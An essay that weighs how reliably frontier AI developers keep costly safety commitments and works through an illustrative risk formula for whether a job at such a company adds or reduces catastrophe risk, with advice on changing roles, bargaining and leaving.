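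The biological safeguards are the clearest example of a promise that Anthropic kept despite the commercial disadvantage. Its policy required them, and Amodei says that rivals sometimes use the safeguards' strictness as a selling point against the company. He also says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic more, but no promise clearly required it. The company delayed the model because of concerns about hacking, which none of the four thresholds in its policy covers. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large cost without having promised to. This is encouraging, but an engineer has no written rule to check for when it will do so again.

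Amodei says that Calvin's first four items, on chips, computing deals and automated research, are ordinary business and predate his call to slow down. That is a fair answer to a charge of breaking promises, since Anthropic never made a binding promise not to do these things. But the items still matter to someone considering a job there, because they show how hard the company is pushing to advance capabilities. They therefore belong in the estimate of *a*, not *q*.

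It is harder to tell whether the draft bill keeps, weakens or breaks a commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state law on AI safety only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". That position could be expensive for Anthropic, because a company saves money and trouble when it has fewer laws to obey.

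Critics thought the draft fell far short of the condition. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic offered to revise the part on state law only after *Politico* published the draft, which suggests that publicity did more than internal review to hold the company to its position.

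Three of the items in the first row applied rules that Anthropic had already published: the biological safeguards, the military limits and the refusal of Chinese-controlled customers. Anthropic dropped or weakened two others, so it kept three of five costly promises, although reclassifying one doubtful item would change the count to two or four. Most important here, only the promise to stop would have directly limited capabilities work, and Anthropic dropped it.

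Amodei later cited his list to support the view that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. That seems to be true, but Calvin can also be right that the company became less bound by its own rules over the same year.

OpenAI's record is mixed as well. It never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Gallagher also accuses it of releasing a model without required safeguards, which OpenAI denies. But in August it kept its largest training run on hold until new safeguards were in place, roughly as its framework requires for a model at the Critical level.

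### Which promises survive competition

A company finds it easier to keep a promise when the losses from keeping it are limited. Strict biological safeguards lose Anthropic some customers and annoy some scientists, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else. Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies loses it one part of the market. But if a company keeps a promise to stop training, its losses grow for as long as its rivals continue, and it can't know in advance how long that will be.

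This probably explains why the four leading American developers all weakened their pause pledges while keeping many of their other safeguards. Competition gives every developer a reason to spend less on safety, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also argues, but the biological safeguards suggest that developers still keep some burdensome promises under this pressure. Competition seems to most weaken promises whose burden on a developer depends on what its competitors do.

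Precise promises also seem vulnerable to being weakened. Once a threshold contains a number, outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it, and the company loses the freedom to interpret the result. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed the numbers from their threshold commitments, as Google DeepMind did. The revised wording may look much like the original but give the company far more discretion.

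OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, even after weakening their pledges to do so. They seem more willing to pause when they choose the timing and length themselves. This is better than never pausing, but it gives outsiders little to rely on.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay and 14-day waiting period will soon provide another test, since both have lengths that can be checked. If a competitor releases a much better model in December and Anthropic still waits the full six weeks, that will be stronger evidence that it keeps its commitments than if it waits when nothing unusual has happened, because waiting will have been harder.

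### Why a good record under mild pressure says little

A simple model shows how much more outsiders can learn about a developer from promises that require a large sacrifice. Suppose that half of all developers keep every promise. The other half keep 95 per cent of promises that require little sacrifice, but only 10 per cent of those that require a very large one. Outsiders cannot tell which kind a company is.

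Before anyone looks at its record, a company has a 55 per cent chance of keeping a very demanding promise. If it has kept five undemanding promises, the chance rises only to 61 per cent, because most companies that keep promises only when doing so is easy would have kept those too. If it has instead kept one very demanding promise, the chance rises to 92 per cent, and it would take about 45 undemanding promises to provide as much evidence.

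Most companies would presumably break a promise if keeping it required a large enough sacrifice. When a company makes a sacrifice to keep a promise, it shows that its limit is higher than that. By Amodei's account, Anthropic gave up a large part of its lead in the case of Mythos, so its limit was at least that high in the spring of 2026. But it was still ahead when it released the model, and nobody has seen what it would do if keeping a promise meant falling behind for good or running out of money to train the next model.

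The company's circumstances can also change. Anthropic made most of the decisions on Amodei's list before it had public shareholders, and its limit may be different now that a long delay could lower the price of shares its staff hope to sell. Anyone using the older record should adjust for this, though nobody knows by how much.

Failures under mild pressure are more informative. In the model, a company that breaks even one easy promise can't be the steadfast kind, and its chance of keeping a very difficult one falls to 10 per cent. That is too harsh for real life, where careful companies sometimes miss a deadline by accident. Even so, if a company fails to publish a document by the date it promised, as xAI did, outsiders have little reason to expect it to stop a training run worth billions.

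## A worked estimate for two jobs under weak and strong governance

This section applies the formula *C* = *a* × *k* − *m* × *q* × *e* to two invented jobs at two invented companies. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Readers who disagree with one can put in their own.

### The assumed values

Suppose losing a day of preparation raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by *k* = 0.01 percentage points. A full year of extra preparation would then lower that chance by 3.65 points.

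*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper that models how long it is worth delaying superintelligence, gives figures of about this size. In its moderate safety progress case, the risk falls by a tenth each year. A starting risk of 20 per cent therefore falls by 2 percentage points in the first year, or about 0.0055 points a day. A starting risk of 50 per cent falls by about 0.014 points a day.

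Let *e* be 4 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent when a rival leads, it is 16 per cent when this developer leads and keeps its commitment.

The two companies have published the same commitment and differ only in their governance:

| | Danger seen | Someone acts | Decision holds | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak governance | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strong governance | about 0.97 | about 0.97 | about 0.97 | about 0.9 |

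No frontier developer's record yet justifies a *q* of 0.9, so the second company is better than any that an applicant can join today.

The first job is pretraining researcher. An average member of a field of 700 people would bring dangerous capability forward by about half a day a year. If nine-tenths of that would have happened anyway, a year of the researcher's work brings it forward by 0.05 days, or 72 minutes. The job also raises the chance that the company leads (*m*) by 1 in 10,000.

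The second job is a product engineer, who builds features for customers. Here *a* is 0.005 days, or about 7 minutes, and *m* is 1 in 50,000.

### The four results

For the researcher under weak governance, the sum is

*C* = 0.05 × 0.01 − 0.0001 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.0005 − 0.00012 = 0.00038 points

The other three cases work the same way:

| Job | Harm (*a* × *k*) | Benefit, weak | Benefit, strong | *C*, weak | *C*, strong |
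|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 0.0005 | 0.00012 | 0.00036 | +0.00038 | +0.00014 |
| Product engineer | 0.00005 | 0.000024 | 0.000072 | +0.000026 | −0.000022 |

Strong governance removes almost two-thirds of the risk that the researcher adds, but the researcher's job still makes the world more dangerous. Strong governance also turns the product engineer's job from slightly harmful to slightly helpful.

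These risks are small, but they affect many people. If the catastrophe killed everyone, 0.00038 percentage points would amount to about 30,000 expected deaths. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, avoiding the risk from one year of the researcher's work would be worth $38 to each American, or about $13 billion to the whole country. These totals are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but they give a fair reason to think that one job can matter.

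### The break-even condition

The condition for a job to add no risk overall can be rearranged as

*q* × *e* = *a* × *k* / *m*

For the researcher, the right-hand side is 0.0005/0.0001, or 5 points. The left-hand side is 1.2 points under weak governance and 3.6 under strong governance, and it would be only 4 even if the promise were certain to hold. With these values, no improvement in governance can make the researcher's job reduce risk.

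The engineer's job breaks even at 2.5 points, which requires a *q* of 0.625. The quality of the company's promises therefore matters a great deal to the engineer.

The condition depends on the ratio of *a* to *m*, so a person's replaceability usually affects the size of *C* but not its sign. Arguing that someone else would do the work can therefore make a harmful job look less harmful, but not helpful. If the researcher were half replaceable instead of nine-tenths, *a*, *m* and the risk the job adds would all be about five times as large.

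### Repairing the weakest stage

Suppose the weakly governed company can afford to raise only one of its three chances to 0.97. The results differ a lot:

| Stage repaired | New *q* |
|---|---|
| Seeing the danger (from 0.8) | 0.36 |
| Deciding to act (from 0.75) | 0.39 |
| Making the decision hold (from 0.5) | 0.58 |

The last repair raises *q* the most because that stage was the weakest. It nearly doubles *q* and brings the engineer's job close to break-even. Repairing only the other two stages would raise *q* to just 0.47.

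A company in this position would benefit more from a board committee that can keep a halt in place, or a penalty large enough to make reversing the halt unprofitable, than from better tests. It might be tempted to buy the tests anyway, because they are easy to announce and don't restrict its managers. A company that rarely notices danger should start with better tests.

### Which guesses change the answer

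The next table shows how far one value would have to move, with the others unchanged, for each job to start reducing risk.

| The job reduces risk if | Researcher, weak | Researcher, strong | Engineer, weak | Engineer, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* is below (points per day) | 0.0024 | 0.0072 | 0.0048 | 0.0144 |
| *e* is above (points) | 16.7 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| *m* is above | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 72,000 |

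The two results under strong governance are fragile, because a change of about 40 per cent in any one of these values can reverse either of them, and nobody knows *k* that precisely. If *k* were 0.0055, the lower of the two figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher's job under strong governance would reduce risk by about 0.00009 points. The result for the researcher under weak governance is much more robust, since one of the values would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to reverse it.

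The engineer's result also depends on *a*. 80,000 Hours points out that good products attract investment, which can pay for faster basic progress. If this doubled the engineer's *a* without changing *m*, the job would add risk even under strong governance.

Some people reject the value of *e*. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* answers "No" to every engineer who asks about working at a frontier developer, on the grounds that none of the companies is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. In the formula, that belief puts *e* close to zero, so every job that speeds up progress adds risk, however good the company's governance is.

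Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when someone multiplies probabilities that could each be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The engineer's job under strong governance then reduces risk at the two lower values, but it adds 0.00011 points on average because the increase at 0.1 outweighs both reductions. Someone who wants to minimise expected risk should therefore turn the job down, but should know that the decision depends entirely on the highest value of *k*. The average would also change if *e* were higher when *k* is 0.1, as it might be if progress were explosive.

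Even the sign of *k* is somewhat uncertain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that an AI takeover is probably less likely if advanced AI arrives later, since society will have learned more and spent more on prevention. Its best counterargument is that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them.

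The values of *C* deserve no more trust than the estimates in the same research note. Its two authors each multiplied four guessed probabilities to estimate how well the future would go if people avoided a takeover. For AI research that becomes fully automated by 2027, one got 0.21 and the other 0.044. Both estimated that the future would go better if this happened in 2035, but they said that a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on another day, could easily have changed the ranking.

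### What the sum leaves out

Strong governance should also slow the company down, but the formula keeps *a* fixed. If holds that wait for safeguards cancelled more than 28 per cent of the time the researcher saved, the job under strong governance would stop adding risk, provided the holds didn't also reduce *m*. This is probably the formula's most important omission for anyone considering capabilities work at a careful company.

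If rivals copied the commitment and this reduced *e* from 4 points to 2, the engineer's job under strong governance would add 0.000014 points.

If the commitment's reputation drew a hundred more pretraining researchers into frontier work at the strongly governed company, together they would add about 0.014 points of risk a year. The commitment itself lowers risk by much more, 1.8 points if the company has an even chance of leading. A commitment with a low *q* could attract just as many researchers but lower risk far less.

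The sum counts only catastrophes, although delay also does harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure much of what kills them. Those deaths are about 0.002 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence could prevent them all, the net harm from losing a day of preparation would fall only from 0.01 to about 0.008 points, which reverses none of the four results. The paper's own model uses a death rate much higher than the real one, assuming that everyone has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. With that assumption, the researcher's job under strong governance would do more good than harm.

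Finally, a negative *C* doesn't show that it is right to take part. In this example, the better company still runs a 16 per cent risk of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate even a 10 per cent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Someone who objects on moral grounds to taking part can reasonably refuse even a job that slightly reduces the risk.

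### What to do with the result

Someone whose result looks like the researcher's under weak governance should decline the job. 80,000 Hours thinks avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI is a pretty reasonable rule of thumb, though not one that always decides the matter. It suggests other places to work, including the American and British government institutes for AI security, think tanks, evaluators such as METR, university groups, and companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier.

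Changing roles can achieve much of the same effect. Under weak governance, moving from the researcher's job to the engineer's cuts the added risk by 93 per cent. A move into security or monitoring could reduce risk further, because that work can raise *q* or *e* directly. The applicant should get the new duties in writing, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing roles to try out for others.

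Staff can also bargain. Nolan reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they should "take this moment to call for different conditions". By this estimate, bargaining is worthwhile if people act together. At a company with an even chance of leading, each percentage point added to *q* lowers the risk by 0.02 points. A hundred researchers under weak governance add 0.038 points a year, so raising *q* by two points would offset a year's harm.

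They should ask for things they can check, such as an on-call person outside the team who can stop a training run, or 90 days' notice before the company weakens a commitment. A board has far more power to raise *q*. If it raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.9, it would remove 1.2 points of risk, which is more than the amount that 3,000 such researchers add in a year.

The engineer under strong governance has a reasonable case for staying, but a narrow one. If the first two chances remain at 0.97, the job starts adding risk once a decision to stop has less than about a two-in-three chance of surviving. These signs should lower an employee's estimate of *q*:

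- The company weakens a commitment when a model is close to triggering it.
- It relaxes a safeguard because a rival has a weaker one. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies' frameworks indicate that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models.
- Staff start using a new model before anyone outside the team that built it has assessed the risks.
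- An outside evaluator loses access, or the company drops a check before it is finished.
- Safety researchers lose computing power in the weeks before a launch.
- Someone with oversight duties leaves early and without a clear explanation. At OpenAI, for example, that could be the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined its board and safety committee in September 2026.

A change in the employee's own work matters too, because it can raise *a* even if the company is as careful as before. An engineer who joined to build customer features and now spends most of the week on reinforcement learning should redo the estimate.

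Leaving makes sense when the coming year's work would add risk and neither a new role nor bargaining can fix that. The acceleration from earlier years has already happened, so it shouldn't affect the decision. An employee also doesn't have to wait for proof of wrongdoing. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He left after four months and gave up his Anthropic shares, but still held some in OpenAI.

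Few people can give up that much money easily. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to regularly ask themselves whether they could still leave. This is easiest in the first year, before they need the salary to pay a mortgage.
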